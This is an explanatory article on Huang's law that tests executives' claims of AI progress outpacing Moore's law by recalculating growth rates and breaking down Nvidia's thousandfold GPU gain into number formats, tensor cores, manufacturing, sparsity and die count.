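# Huang's law and the claim that AI progress outpaces Moore's law

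## What does Moore's law say, and how are rates of progress compared?

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval, about two years since 1975. For half a century it has been the usual standard for measuring progress in computing. Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, is a newer and looser idea. It holds that graphics processing units, the chips that run most artificial intelligence (AI), improve at AI work much faster than Moore's law. Other chip makers and AI companies make similar claims, some about chips and some about the falling price of AI. Whether any of these claims is right depends on what is measured and which of several versions of Moore's law it is compared with.

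### What Moore counted

In 1965 Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor. Integrated circuits, which put a whole circuit on one piece of silicon, were expensive and used mostly in military machines. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that they would become the cheap way to make electronics. He reasoned that a simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it carries, so each extra transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor lowers the cost per component. Past some point, the added complexity ruins so many chips during manufacture that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, later put the 1962 figure at about ten.

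The number of components per chip at which each component cost least had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling yearly for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of what it was within five years.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth in components per chip into its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area since 1959, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these give a factor of 640, whereas annual doubling over the period would give about 65,000. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he mainly meant removing wasted space between components. But the newest memory chips had hardly any wasted space left, and he saw room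 for at most another factor of four. With only bigger chips and finer lines to rely on, he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore's 1975 calculation was less reliable than it looks. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi points out that the last chip on Moore's curve stored 16,384 bits and was plotted near 32,000 components, while the calculation assumed about 64,000. Chips of that type then failed as memories because stray particles from the packaging corrupted the stored bits. Moore had expected progress to slow after five years, but he acknowledged in 1995 that the slowdown had begun immediately. Tuomi also notes that Moore tracked the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1965, but the most complex chip that anyone could make in 1975. Intel's *Press Kit* includes cost again in its definition, which says that transistors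 double every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

Neither version of Moore's law is about speed. Doubling the number of transistors may make a chip faster, or it may just let the chip hold more data. Tuomi gives an example from 1998, when Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory that Intel had moved onto the chip.

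### Where the 18 months come from

Moore attributed the 18-month doubling that many people quote as Moore's law to an Intel colleague, Dave House, in remarks reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. "I never said 18 months," Moore told an interviewer in 1997, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. House reasoned that computer performance would double every 18 months because the number of components doubled every two years and the transistors were also getting faster. An 18-month doubling is a gain of 2.52 times in two years. On House's reasoning, a factor of 2 comes from more transistors and the remaining factor of 1.26 from faster ones.

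According to Tuomi, people then applied the number to transistor counts in the 1980s, to the power of microprocessors at the start of the 1990s, and later in that decade to the computing power that a fixed sum would buy. These are separate claims, so evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

As a statement about transistors, 18 months is plainly wrong. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 of them in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which works out at a doubling every 24 to 25 months. Had the count doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have needed about 1.5 billion. Tuomi finds that the path between those endpoints was uneven, with doubling times of roughly 22 months in the first decade and 54 months across the early Pentium families. (Oddly enough, Moore's 1965 forecast of a tenfold fall in cost over five years does imply a halving every 18 months, though he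 never gave that as the source of the figure.)

The pace has slowed more recently. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, called Moore's law "alive and well" in 2022. By the end of 2023, he put the doubling time closer to three years, according to The Chip Letter.

### Dennard scaling and its end

A second regularity, Dennard scaling, let House assume that transistors would get faster as well as more numerous. Moore had remarked in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) gave rules for shrinking the kind of transistor that digital chips use. The rules divide all the transistor's dimensions and voltages by some factor κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties. This leaves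 the electric field inside unchanged, so the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. They built devices at full size and at one-fifth of that size, and the measured current-voltage curves nearly matched after rescaling by a factor of five.

What this does to a whole chip takes one line of algebra, which the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out. The power that a chip draws per unit of area is the product of four things: the number of gates (the small switching circuits that carry out logic) in that area, the capacitance of each gate (the charge it must move per volt), the clock rate, and the square of the voltage. After one round of shrinking,

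power density = κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1

so that it stays constant. A typical κ was 1.4. Each new generation of chips therefore offered twice as many gates and a clock 1.4 times as fast, for the same power and at about the same cost. An existing program ran faster on the new chip with no change to the program.

The weak point was the voltage. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Shrinking the transistor doesn't change that relation. Dennard and colleagues reported in 1974 that the devices fail to scale in this respect, but it mattered little for some thirty years. From around 2005, designers could no longer cut voltages in step with size without unacceptable leakage. If the voltage stays fixed, the last term in the formula becomes 1 and power density doubles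 with every generation, which no cooling system can keep up with for long.

Manufacturers responded by holding clock rates roughly level and using the additional transistors for more parallel processor cores. Transistor counts kept rising, but the speed of ordinary processors no longer kept pace. According to course slides from Simon Fraser University, processor performance grew about 52% a year until about 2003, then 23%, then 12% from 2011, and most recently 3–4%. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 20 months, a little over three years, six years, and roughly 20 years. A chip can therefore look spectacular compared with the recent progress of ordinary processors but much less so compared with Moore's law, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

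After Dennard scaling ended, extra transistors mainly helped with work that can be split into many calculations done at the same time, such as graphics and AI.

### Some terms for AI hardware

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it also suits AI models, which consist largely of big arrays of numbers. Running a model mostly means multiplying and adding these numbers. A floating-point operation is one such multiplication or addition, on numbers in a format that covers both very large and very small values. Chip makers state speed in floating-point operations per second.

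The figure on a specification sheet is usually peak throughput, the most operations per second that the chip could do in theory. Real programs achieve less because the arithmetic circuits spend part of their time waiting for data. Peak throughput depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number and on whether the maker counts multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. Two peak figures are comparable only if they match on both.

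Training means adjusting a model's numbers until it performs well, and inference means running the finished model to get answers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies that sell access to these models usually charge by the million tokens.

### Putting rates in a common form

One company may advertise a thousandfold gain in a decade and another a price that falls tenfold a year. Comparing them takes three short formulas. If something improves by a total factor G over T years, and ln is the natural logarithm, then

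- annual factor: a = G^(1/T)
- doubling time in years: D = ln 2 / ln a
- log rate: r = ln a = (ln G) / T

The annual factor is how many times better something gets in one year. For falling prices, G is the old price divided by the new one. The log rate gives "twice as fast" a definite meaning. Because growth compounds, the ratio of two total gains depends on the length of the period measured, but the ratio of two log rates does not. A trend with twice the log rate of another doubles in half the time.

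A thousandfold gain in ten years has a log rate of 0.69 per year, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91. That is a doubling every year. Moore's law, with a doubling every 24 months, has a log rate of 0.35. The thousandfold trend is therefore twice as fast, and after ten years its total gain is 31 times as large (1,000 compared with 32). Both comparisons are correct, though the larger number tends to look more impressive in a presentation.

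| Rate as stated | Annual factor | Doubling time | Gain in ten years | Log rate | Speed relative to Moore's law at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 24 months | 1.41 | 24 months | 32 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Doubling in 18 months | 1.59 | 18 months | about 100 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times in ten years | 2.0 | 12 months | 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times in eight years | 2.37 | 9.6 months | about 5,600 | 0.86 | 2.5 |
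| Tenfold a year | 10 | 3.6 months | 10 billion | 2.30 | 6.6 |

Doubling every two years produces a 32-fold gain over a decade, while doubling every 18 months produces a gain of about 100-fold. Choosing one version of Moore's law over the other can therefore change the benchmark threefold. A thousandfold gain in a decade is 10 times the gain at the 18-month rate and 31 times the gain at the two-year rate. It is 100 times the gain at Gelsinger's three-year rate, which would be only about tenfold. Two years is the fairest default because it is Moore's own figure and close to the long-run record for Intel's processors.

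The dates matter as much, because a thousandfold gain over eight years instead of ten implies more than five times as much progress when projected across a full decade. The 10 billion in the bottom row is what a tenfold yearly price drop would compound to over ten years. It is not a forecast, since a price that fell tenfold last year may not do so nine more times.

### Three ways to outpace Moore's law

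A claim to have outpaced Moore's law can mean three things. The first is that each chip does more operations per second. This is the easiest to show from specification sheets, but also the easiest to inflate, because a maker can raise the figure by selling a larger chip that costs more and draws more power.

Progress may mean more operations per dollar or per watt, which removes that advantage. This meaning is closest to Moore's 1965 article, which was about making components cheaper, and to the gains in energy efficiency that Dennard scaling once brought along with cheaper components.

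The claim that AI progress outpaces Moore's law may also refer to the falling cost of an AI result of a given quality, such as a correct answer to a certain kind of question. Better chips lower that cost, but so do smaller models that do the work of larger ones, more efficient software, and sellers who accept thinner margins. The price can therefore fall sharply even when nobody buys new chips.

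## Who says AI is outpacing Moore's law, and on which measures?

The first claims were about chips, and claims about prices came later. In March 2018, at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference (GTC), Jensen Huang said the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, whereas Moore's law would have made them ten times faster. "There's a new law going on," he said, calling it supercharged. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* reproduces the passage, which includes the fact that the 25-fold speed-up was for molecular dynamics, a kind of simulation that tracks how atoms and molecules move, and not for AI. Later retellings often leave out this detail.

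A 25-fold gain in five years is an annual factor of 1.90, or a doubling every 13 months. Huang's baseline of tenfold in five years assumes a doubling every 18 months, a figure that Moore disowned. Moore's own figure, a doubling every 24 months, gives only a 5.7-fold gain in five years. Huang's baseline was therefore harder to beat, and the GPUs came out 2.5 times ahead of it instead of 4.4 times ahead.

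Huang had argued along these lines before. Ramsundar's *The Advent of Huang's Law* (2018) recalls him making a similar case at a Stanford colloquium a couple of years earlier, and an undated article reposted as APH Networks' *Nvidia's CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead* reports him talking of a "Hyper Moore's Law". The name that stuck came from Tekla Perry, who covered the 2018 conference for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to Perry's *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (2018), Huang wanted people to count advances in architecture, memory, algorithms and the links between chips, as well as circuits on a chip. This measure is much broader than Moore's count of components and can't be read off a specification sheet.

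Huang's AI example in 2018 included the gain from using more GPUs. In 2012, training the image-recognition network AlexNet took six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. In 2018, it took 18 minutes on Nvidia's new DGX-2 server, nearly 500 times as fast. But the DGX-2 held 16 GPUs, so the gain per GPU was about 60 times, or roughly a doubling every year. A reader commenting on Perry's summary objected that the server also cost 500 times as much as the two cards, which would mean buyers got no more training per dollar.

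Christopher Mims popularized the name in a September 2020 Wall Street Journal article, which Slashdot's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* quotes at length. By his definition, the chips behind AI "more than double in performance every two years". The evidence he cited implies a much faster rate. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told him that Nvidia's chips had improved by a factor of 317 on an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020. Over seven and a half years, that averages a factor of 2.16 a year, or 4.6 every two years.

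The definition sets only a minimum pace, that of Moore's law. A chip maker could almost meet it by turning every extra transistor into extra speed, with no other improvements. Dally's figure describes a trend more than twice as fast. Anyone who mentions Huang's law without a number could mean either pace.

Some accounts credit Mims with the name because he wrote "I call it Huang's Law". Nvidia credits IEEE Spectrum in a text that appears in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law*. In the same text, Nvidia says a single GPU's performance on AI inference rose a thousandfold in a decade.

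### From one chip to a whole site

By January 2025 Huang was making the claim about whole systems. "Our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law," he told a reporter around the CES trade show in Las Vegas, according to TechSpot. He cited a data-center product that Nvidia said ran AI inference more than 30 times as fast as its predecessor. If the two products were two years apart, speed grew about 5.5 times a year. A couple of months earlier, he had forecast on a podcast that performance would double or triple every year for a decade. LongPort reported that he called this a "super Moore's Law curve."

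At GTC in March 2026, Huang compared two generations of Nvidia hardware (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). Nvidia linked Hopper GPUs in groups of eight, while Grace Blackwell links 72 in a rack, a cabinet of hardware that works as one computer. Huang said that Moore's law would have given about 1.5 times the performance, that Nvidia had delivered 35 times as much per watt, and that an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis had put the figure at 50. A 35-fold increase over two years is equivalent to a 5.9-fold increase each year.

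The figure of 35 applies at one speed of response, where Huang thought AI companies would earn most of their money. In his simplified example of a site that divides its power equally among four classes of service, from free to premium, Blackwell brought in five times the revenue of Hopper. Some of Nvidia's gains don't need new hardware. Huang showed a software update that took the same machines from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000.

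Huang gave a bigger figure later in the speech, saying that a one-gigawatt site would increase its token output 350-fold in two years, from 2 million to 700 million, or about 18.7-fold a year. This estimate uses the same simplified arithmetic and depends on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, parts of which the company did not plan to ship until later in 2026.

The other number was "40 million times more compute in just ten years", or a factor of 5.8 a year. The starting point was the 2016 DGX-1, a computer with eight GPUs and a peak of 170 teraflops (trillion floating-point operations per second). One Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs and a peak of 3.6 million teraflops. That is about 21,000 times the DGX-1's peak, so the 40 million figure must include much more than one rack's peak throughput.

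Comparing individual GPUs is more informative. Each GPU in the new rack has about 2,350 times the peak throughput of each GPU in the old machine, which is an improvement by a factor of 2.17 a year over ten years. Dally's figure from 2020 was 2.16. Both figures include the effect of storing numbers in fewer bits. By Nvidia's own figures, single chips have kept improving at about the same pace, and the headline rate rose because Huang began comparing larger and larger systems.

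Huang's estimates of the gain vary. In a Stanford lecture, also in 2026, he put it at "somewhere between 100,000x and 1,000,000x" over ten years, according to The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*, and said that the difference doesn't matter with numbers so big. But it does change the annual rate, which is 3.2x at the low end and 4.0x at the high end. Both are well below the 5.8x in the keynote.

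In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang illustrated his goal with someone who adds 10,000 computers and would like the work to go a million times faster. Most of the speed-up in that example comes from buying more computers, and only the remaining factor of 100 comes from each computer working faster. He calls his method co-design, which means designing the chips, networks, software and algorithms together. He argued for it again in Berlin in October 2026 but gave no rate of improvement. He said Moore's law had basically reached its end, so everything from the chip to the algorithm needed to be designed as a whole, according to a Chinese news report, 每日经济新闻's *英伟达黄仁勋* (2026).

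Another millionfold figure measures demand for computing, not how fast computers improve. In the March keynote, Huang said this demand had grown a million times in two years. He calculated this by multiplying a 10,000-fold rise in the computation that AI work requires by a 100-fold rise in use.

### The baseline moved too

The rate Huang cites for Moore's law has fallen over the years. In 2018 he put it at tenfold in five years, a doubling every 18 months. His figure in the 2026 keynote was 1.5 times, which, spread over two years, is a doubling every 41 months. *YouTube Research* (2026), a set of notes on an interview from that April, puts Moore's law at about 25% a year, or a doubling every 37 months. At Stanford, Huang compared a 50-fold gain in two years with a twofold gain from Moore's law, which is the standard doubling every 24 months. But The AI Corner's account of the same lecture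 also puts Moore's law at tenfold in a decade, or a doubling every 36 months.

A slower baseline of tenfold per decade is defensible as a description of the present, and it is close to Gelsinger's three-year doubling time. But it also makes GPU gains look larger by comparison. Against that baseline, the 25-fold gain that Huang announced in 2018 would have beaten Moore's law by a factor of 7.9.

### Altman's tenfold a year

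Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known claim about prices. In February 2025, he wrote in *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he gave as "2x every 18 months". On a logarithmic scale, the price decline he claimed is 5.0 times as fast as his version of Moore's law.

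"A given level" means capability is held fixed, but Altman's example compares two different models. He wrote that the price per token fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If GPT-4o was at least as good as GPT-4 and needed no more tokens for the same job, the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell at least as far.

The example also shows a faster fall than the rule it is meant to illustrate. Even if the 150-fold fall took a full 18 months, it works out to about 28-fold a year. The essay's only evidence is one pair of models from one company, which is weak support for a general rate.

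Altman's first observation in the same essay is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. A company that cut its costs by nine-tenths and spent the savings on a larger model would gain one such increment, rather than a tenfold increase in intelligence. Altman gave no yearly rate for growth in capability.

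He returned to the price claim in July 2025, when he said that OpenAI was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter", as Fortune (2025) reported. Huang expects a wider spread of prices. In his March 2026 keynote he described a free service and others at $3, $6, $45 and perhaps one day $150 per million tokens, with larger models and faster answers at the higher prices. The two views are compatible because a token from the best model is a different product from a free one, but cheaper production need not lower the average price. Huang also said that cloud companies were charging more for Ampere GPUs, even though Nvidia had first shipped them some six years before and had since released better chips.

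### The claims by measure

The table shows each claim as an annual factor. The last column is the claim's logarithmic growth rate divided by that of Moore's law, taken as a doubling every 24 months even if the speaker used a different baseline. For claims about one product generation, a generation counts as two years.

| What is measured | Speaker and year | Stated gain | Annual factor | Speed relative to Moore's law |
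|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a chip on scientific simulations | Huang, 2018 | 25 times in 5 years | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| Performance of AI chips, no test named | Mims, 2020 | More than 2 times in 2 years | Above 1.41 | Above 1.0 |
| Peak throughput of a chip | Dally, 2020 | 317 times in 7.5 years | 2.16 | 2.2 |
| Peak throughput of a chip | Dally, 2023 | 1,000 times in 10 years | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Throughput of a whole system | Huang, 2018 (AlexNet) | Nearly 500 times in about 6 years | 2.8 | 3.0 |
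| Throughput of a whole system | Huang, January 2025 | More than 30 times in one generation | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Throughput of a whole system | Huang, 2026 (Stanford) | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times in 10 years | 3.2 to 4.0 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Throughput of a whole system | Huang, March 2026 | 40 million times in 10 years | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Energy per token | Huang, March 2026 | 35 times per watt in one generation | 5.9 | 5.1 |
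| Energy per token | Huang, March 2026 | 350 times the tokens from one gigawatt in 2 years | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| Price of a given level of AI | Altman, 2025 | 10 times in 1 year | 10 | 6.6 |
| Price per token | Altman, 2025 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | About 150 times in at most 18 months | 28 or more | 9.6 or more |
| Model capability | Altman, 2025 | Grows with the logarithm of resources | None given | None given |

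The chip rows all show progress at about twice the speed of Moore's law or a little less, except for Mims's definition, which is open-ended. The rates above 5 a year are all for whole systems, energy or prices. Several of them cover two years or less, so they are weak evidence about progress over a decade.

Each company's chief measures progress by something close to what the company sells. Nvidia sells hardware, and its revenue in fiscal 2026 was $215.9 billion, up 65% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). Huang said in March that a one-gigawatt site costs about $40 billion before any computers go in. The site's power supply can't grow, so its revenue depends on how many tokens it produces per watt. This is a sound argument for a buyer who is short of power, and it is also a reason to buy each new generation of Nvidia's products, for which Huang said he saw at least $1 trillion of demand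 through 2027.

OpenAI sells access to models and needs enormous amounts of computing power to run them. Altman argues in his essay that lower prices lead to much more use and that there is no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop. Perry and Mims are journalists and did not sell chips, but the numbers they reported came from Huang and Dally.

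## Where does Nvidia's thousandfold gain come from?

Bill Dally set out the basis for Nvidia's thousandfold claim in August 2023 at Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally charted seven Nvidia GPUs. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 of 2022 could do 4,000 trillion, or 1,015 times as many.

Dally titled the chart "inference performance", but it shows peak throughput, and the type of operation varies by chip. The figures are for 32-bit numbers on the K20X, 16-bit numbers on the V100 of 2017, and 8-bit numbers on the H100. For the two newest chips, the A100 of 2020 and the H100, Dally also counted multiplications by zero that the hardware skips, a feature called sparsity. Without them (the "dense" figure), the H100 does 2,000 trillion operations per second. The A100 does 624 trillion dense and 1,248 trillion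 with sparsity, according to an earlier set of Dally's slides hosted by ACM, a computing society. The 317-fold gain that Dally gave Mims in 2020 matches the larger A100 figure, while the dense figure would give a 158-fold gain.

### The four factors

Dally attributed the gain to four causes, which multiply to exactly a thousand:

16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the gain is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77 and that of 1,000 is 6.91, so the factor of 16 accounts for 40% of the gain. Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) later extended the chart to the B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU with a peak of 20,000 trillion operations per second. That is about 5,000 times the peak of the K20X 12 years earlier, or growth of 2.03 times a year, almost the same pace as before.

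| Cause | K20X to H100, ten years | Share of the gain | K20X to B200, 12 years | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Second die | none | none | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |

Dally mostly calculates these factors in terms of energy. A chip can shed only so much heat, which limits the power it can use. Power is the energy per operation multiplied by operations per second, so if each operation takes half the energy, the chip can do twice as many operations per second for the same power.

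Going from 32 bits to 8 counts as a factor of 16 rather than 4 because the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. According to the estimates on Dally's slides, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2, a ratio of about 16. The K20X did its AI work in 32 bits because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing. These figures don't show whether an AI model's answers are as good with 8 bits.

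On a finished chip, however, halving the bits usually only doubles the speed. Dally lists the H100 at 1,000 trillion dense operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes this doubling as the normal pattern. At that rate, going from 32 bits to 8 gives a factor of 4, and the other factor of 4 has to come from something else, such as more arithmetic circuits on the chip.

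The updated breakdown isn't consistent on this point. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) credited the first two halvings with a factor of 4 each and the last, from 8 bits to 4, with almost as much. Those would multiply to nearly 64, but he gave the total as 32, so he must have counted the last step as a factor of 2.

### How a tensor core saves energy

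Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it to find out which operation to perform, and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that this preparation takes about 30 picojoules, using energy figures for an old 45-nanometer manufacturing process. The arithmetic for the simplest useful AI instruction, which multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds a third, takes only 1.5 picojoules. The preparation therefore uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic, or 95% of the total.

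Ordinary processors use far more energy on overhead than GPUs do. On the same slides, an instruction on a smartphone-class processor takes 250 picojoules, of which the addition itself takes 0.03. Much of the difference arises because an ordinary processor, unlike a GPU, predicts which instructions it will need next and sometimes has to throw the work away.

An instruction's overhead is about the same however much arithmetic it performs, so Nvidia put more arithmetic into each instruction. Its first step was a dot product instruction, which multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results. The much bigger step came in 2017, when the V100 introduced the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies small matrices (grids of numbers) in a single instruction.

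The first tensor cores multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added the result to a third. The final matrix has 16 entries, and each needs four multiplications and four additions, which makes 128 operations. Together they take 110 picojoules, but the GPU uses the 30 picojoules of overhead only once for the whole set.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Total energy per operation |
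|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four-way dot product | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Four-by-four matrix multiply and add | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

From the first row to the last, the energy per operation falls by a factor of 14, close to the 12.5 that Dally attributes to instructions. Almost all the saving comes from lower overhead. The arithmetic itself uses slightly more energy per operation in the tensor core (0.86 picojoules) than in the simple instruction (0.75 picojoules).

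Published figures for the remaining overhead differ because some are a share of the arithmetic energy and others are a share of the total. Dally's slides give 22% for the matrix instruction, while Stanford's *Hardware Acceleration of DNNs* (2024), a set of course slides, cites his 2018 estimate of 27%. The overhead of 30 picojoules is 27% of the arithmetic energy and about 21% of the total. Dally's 2,000% figure for the simple instruction is a share of the arithmetic energy, so the comparable figure is 27%.

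This gain is nearly used up. In the Singapore lecture, Dally put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%. Even if Nvidia removed all of it, the energy per operation would fall by only about a tenth.

### What the manufacturing factor includes

Over the decade, Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometer manufacturing process to a 5-nanometer one, which contributed only a factor of 2.5 to the thousandfold gain, according to Nvidia's own write-up of the talk (Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*). Process names are labels more than measurements. Dally said in Singapore that going from 28 nanometers to 4 should have given a factor of about seven if the names were literal measurements, but the spacing between the wires on the chip, which he thinks matters more, had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three.

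Dally measures the manufacturing factor by performance per watt, so it covers the energy an operation saves because its transistors and wires are smaller, but not the extra transistors that fit on the chip. If wires are almost three times as close together in both directions, roughly eight times as much circuitry should fit in the same area. Some of that space went to tensor cores, whose benefit Dally counts in the instructions factor.

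An IEEE Spectrum article about the talk, reposted by StatNano (2023), labels the factor of 2.5 "Moore's Law". That is misleading, because Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not performance per watt. The growth in component counts contributed more than 13% of the gain, because denser chips gave Nvidia far more room for the circuits that carry out the complex instructions. How much more can't be determined from Dally's figures.

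The breakdown also doesn't list higher power consumption as a factor. Dally reports that the B200 does 5,000 times as many operations per second as the K20X but only 1,250 times as many per unit of energy, so it must draw about four times the power. The second die explains a factor of two. The other factor of two is included somewhere in the gains that Dally credits to better engineering. Excluding the second die, those gains multiply to 2,400, nearly twice the measured gain in efficiency. The factors are best read as rough attributions rather than measurements.

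Without number formats and sparsity, instructions and manufacturing together give 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31 times in ten years, compared with 32 times under Moore's law. By Dally's accounting, everything the H100 gained beyond a doubling every two years came from using fewer bits and skipping zeros. This result depends on crediting number formats with a factor of 16. If they get only the factor of 4 that shows up in throughput, the remainder is 125 times in ten years, or 1.62 times a year, which is 1.4 times the speed of Moore's law.

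### The version at Computex 2024

Huang presented a faster thousandfold gain at the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2024. He said computing power for AI had grown a thousandfold in only eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's 2016 Pascal GPUs to 20,000 trillion on its new Blackwell GPUs, IoT World Today reported. The ratio of those figures is 1,053, which means growth by a factor of 2.39 per year.

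The figure for the older chip, the P100, is for 16-bit numbers, while Blackwell's is for 4-bit numbers. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) divided the gain by 4 to adjust for this, which gave 263. It did not adjust for sparsity or the second die. The 20,000 trillion figure is the B200's peak with sparsity, which is why Dally's breakdown for that chip includes a factor of 2 for skipped zeros. The table removes each of these effects in turn.

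| What the comparison still includes | Divide by | Gain in eight years | Annual factor | Speed relative to Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as Huang presented it | | 1,053 | 2.39 | 2.5 |
| Sparsity and two dies, both chips at 16 bits | 4 | 263 | 2.01 | 2.0 |
| Two dies, both chips at 16 bits | 2 | 132 | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| One die, both chips at 16 bits | 2 | 66 | 1.69 | 1.5 |
| Moore's law, doubling every 24 months | | 16 | 1.41 | 1.0 |

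(Dally's chart puts the P100 at 21.2 trillion operations per second instead of 19. With that figure the last remainder is 59 instead of 66, and the annual factor falls only to 1.67.)

Huang's headline figure thus includes the effects of changes in the kind of arithmetic, in which operations are counted, and in how much silicon makes up one GPU. Removing these leaves about one-sixteenth of the gain, which is still four times what Moore's law would have given over the same eight years. The Next Platform estimates that the throughput of ordinary processors typically grows four- to fivefold in that time, well below even Moore's law.

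For the change in bits, 4 is a better divisor here than the 16 that Dally's energy rule would give, because Huang was comparing throughput. A customer who runs a B200 at 16 bits instead of 4 should lose about three-quarters of its speed, not fifteen-sixteenths. Dividing by 16 would leave a gain of about 16 per die, which matches the pace of Moore's law.

### Two dies or one GPU?

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, called the reticle limit, and Nvidia's largest chips had nearly reached it. Nvidia therefore built the B200 from two dies of the maximum size. "We kind of cheated a little bit," Dally said of this in Singapore. A link carrying 10 terabytes per second joins the dies, and software treats the pair as one GPU.

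Nvidia had sold boards with two dies before the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues list several from the 2010s, including the K80, but a relatively slow switch connected their dies. The B200's faster link is a real improvement and makes it reasonable to call the B200 one product. It is less reasonable to credit better technology for the whole difference between the B200 and the P100, which has one die. Moore might have been more lenient, since his 1975 analysis counted the growing area of chips as part of the trend, but he was counting components on one piece of silicon.

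Another way to account for the extra silicon is to compare throughput per dollar. The Next Platform put the P100 at about $5,000 at launch and expected a Blackwell GPU to cost $35,000 to $40,000, or about 7.5 times as much. The Blackwell price covers both dies, so the calculation uses the full 132-fold gain rather than the 66-fold gain per die. Throughput per dollar therefore rose about 18-fold over eight years, or 1.43-fold a year, which is barely faster than Moore's law. This estimate is rough because the Blackwell price was a forecast and neither price is adjusted for inflation.

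### The jump in 2017

The remainder of 66 also depends on where the comparison starts. The P100 was Nvidia's last big data-center GPU without tensor cores. On Dally's chart, throughput rises 5.9-fold from the P100 to the V100, which came out a year later. That is the largest step between any two neighbouring chips. Both chips' throughput figures are for 16-bit numbers and exclude sparsity.

The gain is much smaller when measured from the V100, which had a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. The B200's dense peak at 16 bits is about 2,500 trillion if each halving of bits doubles throughput. That is a 20-fold gain in seven years, or 1.53 times a year. Per die, the gain is tenfold, or 1.39 times a year, whereas Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain. At fixed precision and without sparsity, a single Nvidia die has therefore improved slightly more slowly than Moore's law since tensor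 cores arrived, and its whole lead over the eight years comes from the first year.

Tensor cores were a real advance, and leaving out the gain from them would be as misleading as assuming that gain will recur. Nvidia has also kept enlarging them, so each instruction now does more arithmetic than it did in 2017. But Nvidia could introduce them only once, and a trend line from 2016 to 2024 spreads that jump evenly over eight years, which makes it look like a steady rate.

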